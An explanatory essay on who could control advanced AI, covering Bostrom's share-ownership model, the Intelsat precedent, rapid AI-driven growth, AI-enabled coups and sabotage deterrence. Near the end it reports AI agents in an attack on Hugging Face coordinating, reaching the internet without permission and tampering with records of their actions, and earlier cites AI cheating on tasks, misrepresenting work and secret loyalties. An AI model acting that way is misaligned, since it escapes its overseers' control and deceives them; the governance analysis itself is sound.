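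*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes keeping AGI development in one or more companies whose shares people and governments around the world can buy. The country where a company is based could still regulate it and block unsafe products, but would promise not to nationalise it. Bostrom thinks this is more realistic than a new international body because it relies on existing property law. It also gives powerful investors a reason to defend the arrangement.

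Bostrom compares this model with a U.S. state project using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. Americans are about 4.2 percent of the world's population, so if they owned the whole project equally, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. Bostrom estimates that the coefficient for global share ownership is 0.90 to 0.92. By this measure, ownership of a company would be slightly less unequal than ownership of the state project if its shares were distributed like shares in general.

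Ownership of real AI companies is far more concentrated than in Bostrom's proposal. After OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, its Foundation and Microsoft together held a majority of the shares. Bostrom acknowledges that even in the company he proposes, poor people would own almost nothing unless governments or charities bought shares for them. Under a state project, an American with no savings would at least have a vote in national elections.

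A shareholder's portion of the profits can also differ from their control over the company. In one version of the model, ordinary shares have one vote each and founders' shares have 1,000. If investors around the world bought a million ordinary shares and the founders kept 1,000 founders' shares, the founders would have half of the votes but only about 0.1 percent of the profits. Bostrom says that ideally both profits and votes would be widely spread.

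A government's promise not to nationalise an AI company creates a commitment problem, because the government could make it while the company was weak and break it once the company had built something valuable. Bostrom suggests spreading data centres across several countries, which could seize the ones on their territory if the government broke its word. Foreign states could also hold keys that would let several of them, acting together, disable important chips.

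Such measures would give a government more to lose by seizing a company, but the events of June 2026 show that a government can do a lot without seizing one. Under Bostrom's model, the host country could still block a product, and foreign shareholders could do little about it in time. Their influence would therefore depend partly on how that country's regulators and courts treated them.

### Intelsat and shared ownership by states

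William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar suggest learning from Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. They consider it a useful alternative model to the Manhattan Project because AGI, like satellites, would have many commercial uses. Intelsat's members invested in the network together and voted in proportion to their shares.

When Intelsat began in 1964, the United States had 61 percent of the votes, enough to block any decision. But important decisions also needed at least 12.5 percentage points of the vote from other members, so the United States could not make those alone. Under a permanent agreement that took effect in 1973, no member could cast more than 40 percent of the votes.

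A similar AI project would let the leading country keep a large share while giving its allies real power. Measured by the number of projects, control would be as concentrated as in a national monopoly. But important decisions would need the agreement of more than one government, which a purely American project would not require.

Those votes would matter only if the allies could enforce them. If all the weights and chips were in the United States, the American government could seize them and leave its partners with only a legal claim. Placing essential parts of the project in different countries would make this harder, but it would also create more places where the weights could be stolen.

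Intelsat also began without the Soviet Union. This made agreement easier than in the Baruch Plan negotiations, which had tried to include the Soviet Union, but it left the main rival free to build its own system. Similarly, an American-led AI project without China could give several allied governments a say, but it could not stop a second project outside the group.

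## How a rapid AI transition could change who holds control

Intelsat's members took nine years to move from their first agreement to a permanent one. If AI advances from today's systems to ones far beyond human ability within months or a few years, governments might have far less time to agree on who controls it. Such a change could suddenly transfer control even if no company, chip or model changed hands, because whoever ran the best systems would gain power before courts, legislatures or rivals could respond.

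### Could AI speed up its own development?

The main reason to expect a rapid transition is that AI companies increasingly use AI to build better AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) considers whether this could compress years of progress into months or less. It cites figures from Anthropic, where AI wrote over 80 percent of the approved code by May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. Between March and August 2026, the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 percent.

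These figures come from Anthropic, which sells AI and used its own models to make the ratings behind the 26 percent. Writing code is also only part of research. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems still disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. Chan and colleagues include senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic, but they think the productivity gains have not yet reached the level that would trigger an explosion.

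Whether a rapid AI transition happens depends partly on how quickly researchers run out of easy improvements. Each improvement takes more work than the last, but it also makes the AI researchers more productive. A number called the returns to research effort, or *r*, compares these two effects once AI does all the research. Progress slows if *r* is below 1, continues at the same pace if it is exactly 1, and accelerates if it is higher.

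Chan and colleagues cite an analysis of past AI progress that estimated *r* at between 1.2 and 1.9 in three fields of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, then within about a year and a half progress would be ten times as fast, and a year's worth at today's pace would take about five weeks.

A shortage of chips might slow a rapid AI transition. Researchers test ideas by running experiments, and nobody yet knows whether those experiments need proportionally more computing power as models grow. If they do, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not cause an explosion in AI capabilities. Training a leading model can also take three months or more, which limits how quickly one generation can follow another.

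### Rulers who need fewer people

Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, officials to govern and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them can refuse. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that sufficiently advanced AI could free rulers from this dependence, even in established democracies.

An illegal order can be much less likely to succeed when it depends on many people. Suppose it needs ten commanders to cooperate, each with an 80 percent chance of obeying, whatever the others do. All ten will obey only about 11 percent of the time. If obedient AI systems replace nine of them, the order succeeds 80 percent of the time. Real commanders watch one another, so their decisions are not independent, but a ruler who needs fewer people still has fewer refusals to fear.

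Davidson and his co-authors worry that AI systems that replace soldiers or officials might be loyal to a leader instead of the law. They also worry that these systems might be secretly loyal to someone involved in building them, and that the institutions using them would fail to detect it. Their third worry is that a few executives or officials might keep the most powerful capabilities to themselves.

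All three risks depend on AI far more capable than today's, and the first two also require armies or governments to give it important work. AI would not be blindly loyal to a leader by default, since many people would insist that it obey the law, but a government in a hurry might leave the rules vague. In one of the paper's scenarios, a country replaces soldiers with robots during a crisis and trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, without making clear which comes first.

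Automation might make a coup harder if military AI followed clear rules. A robot that reliably refused illegal orders would be a better safeguard than a conscript who might obey out of fear. But people outside the leader's control would have to be able to check those rules. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several providers and prevent anyone from directing enough of it to stage a coup. It also recommends that AI companies give several independent parties access to their strongest systems.

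Carvalho (2025) argues in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that rich and powerful people have always depended on the labour of others, which gave them a reason to accept reforms such as public education. If AI and robots did the work, the elite would have less reason to keep those reforms or to support people who had lost their jobs. Carvalho presents this as an unlikely but very bad outcome.

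### How a small lead can become a large one

Power could become concentrated through economic growth alone, without anyone seizing it. Two countries that grow at the same exponential rate keep their relative sizes, but AI might cause a period in which growth rates rise as an economy gets bigger. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought point out that a small initial lead would then become proportionally larger, even if every country were on the same growth path.

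Suppose two countries start with sizes of 1.1 and 1.0. Under exponential growth, a country twice as large adds twice as much in a given time. If growth is instead proportional to the square of a country's size, a country twice as large adds four times as much. In the simplest version, a country that starts at size *s* has size *s* ÷ (1 − *s* × *t*) at time *t*. At time 0.9, the leader's size is 1.1 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 110, while the follower's is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10.

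| Time | Exponential growth: leader and follower | Ratio | Growth with the square of size: leader and follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 and 1.00 | 1.1 | 1.10 and 1.00 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.81 and 1.65 | 1.1 | 2.44 and 2.00 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 2.45 and 2.23 | 1.1 | 9.17 and 5.00 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 2.71 and 2.46 | 1.1 | 110 and 10 | 11 |

The follower stays about 0.09 behind the leader in time throughout, and by the same formula it would reach a size of 110 at about time 0.99. The difference in size becomes huge because so much growth now happens in that short interval. The leader's actions during the interval could therefore decide whether the follower ever catches up.

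MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest several ways the leader in AI could make a temporary lead last. It might buy up scarce minerals and the best sites for power stations, file patents on an unprecedented scale, or shape international rules in its favour. It might also be the first to exploit resources in space.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* concludes that the leading country could eventually produce more than 99 percent of global output without attacking anyone, but only if it tried hard to do so. Selling its best AI abroad, for example, would help other economies grow too.

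### What the growth argument leaves out

The example assumes that the two countries share nothing. If both drew on the same pool of knowledge and grew at the same percentage rate, the ratio between them would stay at 1.1 no matter how fast they grew.

It also assumes that the follower cannot steal what the leader has. If the numbers measured only the quality of each country's AI software, a follower that stole the leader's model at time 0.8 would jump from 5 to 9.17 and match the leader. It would still need enough chips to run the model, and it might fall behind again if it could not develop the next one.

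The formula cannot hold for long, because it makes the leader infinitely large at about time 0.91. Physical limits must slow growth before then. If both countries had to stop growing at a size of 110, the follower would catch up about 0.09 time units after the leader reached that size, unless the leader had used that time to hold the follower back.

Physical limits could also make the process much slower. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine automated factories that could each build another factory every two years. If three-quarters of them did so while the rest made other goods, their number would grow by 75 percent every two years and about tenfold in eight years, which would give other countries time to respond. MacAskill and Moorhouse think much faster growth is possible once robots can build more robots.

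Economists' models cannot settle how fast AI would make the economy grow. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) examined nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, to the idea that AI could cause explosive growth. It found most of them unlikely to be decisive and concluded that explosive growth was plausible but that high confidence was unwarranted.

### Signs that AI capabilities spread

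So far, leading AI companies have not kept their advantages for long. Between July and November 2025, first place in a widely used ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis passed from xAI to OpenAI to Google. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were on average about three months behind the best models overall. By July 2026, an open-weight model was good enough for Hugging Face to use in investigating the attack on its systems.

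A rival can sometimes catch up without a leading model's weights by training its own model on the leading model's answers, a technique called distillation. This works only if the rival can use the leading model, so a company can prevent it by not releasing the model at all.

A company only a few months behind the leading AI developer may still be unable to compete in a rapid transition. If progress became ten times as fast, a company three months behind would lack advances that would take two and a half years to develop at today's pace. Followers might shorten the lag if they could automate their own research just as quickly, but they would need similar computing power.

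Theft might also become harder. Thousands of people at AI companies now know things that competitors want to know. A reader commenting on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that leaks would become much rarer once AI did the research, because no human would know the important secrets. This assumes that a company could stop its AI systems from leaking them, and the attack on Hugging Face gives some reason to doubt this.

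Slow adoption may give others time to respond. A better model does not make a government or an army more powerful until people change how they work, and rules can delay those changes. For example, in 2020, U.S. regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the companies announced their trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a rule requiring at least 15 days' notice may have been partly responsible for the delay.

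The delays that slow AI adoption elsewhere may not affect an AI company. It can use a new model in its own research almost immediately, while a hospital or ministry still needs approval to use the previous one. Slow adoption could therefore widen the gap in AI capabilities between the company and the institutions meant to supervise it.

### What the leading companies keep to themselves

Rankings of released models omit those that companies use only internally. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, predicted that companies would increasingly keep their best systems to themselves. A company may gain more from using an AI that can do the work of AI researchers than from selling it, and the leading company can use such a system to extend its lead. Stix and colleagues warn that a company could accumulate power this way without anyone outside noticing.

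Access to some of the strongest models, such as Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, became more restricted in 2026. The stated reasons concerned security, so these cases do not confirm that companies were trying to keep a commercial advantage. The restrictions still kept most outsiders from using the models or learning from their answers.

*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that measures every layer of the AI supply chain on the same index, finds that concentration rises towards the start of the chain, so the inputs are more concentrated than the models. Several companies may compete to sell models while relying on the same few chip suppliers, which in turn rely on minerals refined mostly in one country. A government whose country is near the start of the chain can put pressure on everyone further along it by refusing an export licence.

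Computing power would matter even more if AI could do the work of experts. Chan and colleagues calculate that a single leading developer already has enough computing power to run AI equivalent to at least millions of top human researchers, if expert-level AI costs about as much to run as today's systems. The largest AI companies now employ only thousands. The five companies that own most of the world's AI computing power could therefore decide who gets such a workforce.

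Carvalho worries that AI companies could punish a country by denying it access to AI that its economy relies on, which would be like a large part of its workforce going on strike. The U.S. government showed in June 2026 that it could also cut off access, when its order led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide. Such a threat is weaker when there are good alternatives, and Carvalho notes that the companies' power depends on how cheaply others can catch up with them.

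### Sabotage by rivals

A country that seemed close to a monopoly on AI far beyond human ability would give its rivals a reason to stop it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that no great power could safely seek such a monopoly, because it would either lose control of the AI and endanger every country, or keep control and have its rivals at its mercy.

Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect rivals to disable such a project before it succeeds. Rivals might start with spying and covert sabotage, and attack data centres openly if that failed. Hendrycks and colleagues call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

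If Hendrycks and colleagues are right, control is spread more widely than the number of leading projects suggests, because any rival able to sabotage a project can block it. Control would still be limited to a few powerful states. The researchers also want those states to cooperate to keep advanced chips away from terrorists and small hostile governments.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak because a nuclear power can retaliate after an attack, whereas sabotage has to come before the project succeeds. Rivals might not know when to act, because a company could automate much of its research without outsiders noticing, as Chan and colleagues point out. Destroying a data centre might also achieve little if its owner had copies of the model's weights and enough chips elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that a very large project would be hard to protect. Putting its data centre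 underground could make construction take three to five times as long, and rivals could interfere in the meantime.

History only partly supports the claim that rivals would act. In the early 1960s, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme but did not, and China tested a bomb in 1964. American leaders had also let the Soviet Union develop one. A government may prefer to live with a stronger rival if an attack could start a war, especially if it expects to catch up.

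The threat of sabotage could also make war more likely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that rapid progress could leave governments unsure of the balance of power and afraid of being overtaken. This is the commitment problem again, with less reliable information about how fast power is shifting. A frightened government might attack a data centre that was only running consumer services. Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections to help rivals avoid such mistakes, possibly carried out by AI systems that could check a project without revealing its secrets.

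Control might also pass to AI systems instead of human rivals. In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had given about 1,200 AI agents separate tasks to do in isolation. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated, got onto the internet without permission and tried to tamper with records of their actions. OpenAI owned the agents and the computers they ran on, but for a time it did not have operational control.

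### Is concentration the lesser evil?

Some people who take these dangers seriously still think wide access would be worse. Most earlier weapons gave their owners limited power. Advanced AI could invent new weapons and help build better AI, so a balance among many holders might not last.

Having more holders also increases the chance that one of them will be reckless or malicious. If each holder has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, independently of the others, the total risk is about 0.3 percent a year with three holders and about 63 percent with a thousand.

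The danger of wide access would depend on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. Chan and colleagues give the example of a virus, which spreads by itself, while people must manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person. Hendrycks and colleagues add that water and power systems can run for years on software with known flaws because their operators cannot easily interrupt service to fix it. They want to restrict technologies that favour attackers and could help someone cause a catastrophe, but to spread those that favour defence.

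Preventing thousands of holders from misusing the technology might require such close surveillance that whoever ran it would have most of the power anyway. Some defenders of concentration also expect a completely secure ruler to behave better than past tyrants did. Rulers have often been cruel because they feared being overthrown or wanted other people's wealth. Someone with loyal, superhuman AI would have no one to fear and could make everyone rich at little cost.

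Critics can reply that such a ruler might be generous, but nobody could make him stay that way. Saudi citizens also cannot enforce their share of the country's oil wealth, though their rulers still need some of them. The people most likely to win a struggle for absolute power may also be unusually ruthless, and they could feel secure only after winning it.

A bad ruler might also become much harder to remove. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a regime could save a copy of a perfectly loyal AI system and keep replacing its workforce with fresh copies. Unlike human supporters, who may change their minds or raise children who disagree with them, the copies would stay loyal.

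The number of holders could also fall anywhere between one and a thousand. With ten holders, the risk in the earlier example would be about 1 percent a year, and the holders might be able to restrain one another. This is closer to Forethought's recommendation to share the strongest systems with several independent parties, which does not require publishing the weights.

The risk depends on how cautious the holders are as well as how many there are. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that governments in a close race might accept a more than 10 percent chance of losing control of their AI. If two governments each took a 10 percent risk, the chance that at least one lost control would be 19 percent, far higher than for ten cautious holders. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that neither concentrated access nor wide diffusion is automatically safe, and that the outcome depends partly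 on whether people can hold the controllers to account and contest their decisions.

### AI compared with earlier technologies

The table compares AI with three technologies that changed hands suddenly. The last column shows how each difference affects a pattern from those earlier cases.

| Question | Nuclear weapons | Telephones | Oil | Advanced AI | Effect on the earlier pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
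| Can others copy it? | The design, but building a bomb takes years | Only by building another network | No | Yes, if they get the weights and have enough chips | Leaks spread control faster |
| Does it need many skilled people? | Yes | Yes | Yes, but governments can hire foreign firms | Yes, but perhaps fewer in future | New holders are less likely to fail for lack of experts |
| Are its physical inputs concentrated? | Yes, especially enriched uranium | Partly, since Bell made most of the equipment | Oil fields are spread out, but a few firms once had most of the tankers and refineries | Yes, especially chips | Suppliers of inputs have more power |
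| Can someone revoke access at a distance? | Sometimes, by withholding launch codes | Yes, by disconnecting users | Only indirectly, for example by a boycott | Yes, unless users have the weights | Control without custody is stronger, except over open-weight models |
| Can former holders withhold cooperation? | Yes, as Russia could | Yes, as AT&T's managers could | Yes in 1951, but less so by the 1970s | Yes, though staff may lose this power | Comebacks that rely on staff become harder |

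A leak of a model's weights could give someone else control of a copy within days, because a thief could use the weights as soon as they had enough chips. The Soviet Union, by comparison, needed four years to build an atomic bomb, even with help from spies. But the thief would get only the current model, just as the patents Bell licensed for free in 1956 covered only what it had already invented.

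AI could also supply some of the expertise that new holders such as Ukraine and the Winthrop Chemical Company lacked. That would help someone who had seized the technology just as much as a legitimate new owner, such as a government that had bought a company.

Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips to enriched uranium and want governments to know where every advanced chip is. They cite a correlation of more than 95 percent between the computing power used to build a model and its test results. But MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls to about a third of its previous level each year. A model that takes 27,000 chips to train today would therefore take about 1,000 in three years. This makes chip controls better at keeping others from having the best models than at permanently keeping them from reaching a given level of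 ability.

An AI company can cut off its customers, just as Moscow could withhold the launch codes from Ukraine, but it can't cut off people who have downloaded the model's weights. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest, however, that chips could check their own location and lock themselves if someone tampers with them. If a government could also lock these chips remotely, it could stop people who had no other chips from running even an open-weight model.

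Sam Altman returned to OpenAI in 2023 partly because hundreds of employees threatened to leave. If AI did most of the company's research, the board could ignore such a threat more easily, and so could a chief executive who wanted to misuse the company's AI. Chip suppliers and data centre owners would keep their leverage for longer, because AI can take over a programmer's work much sooner than it can replace the machines it runs on.
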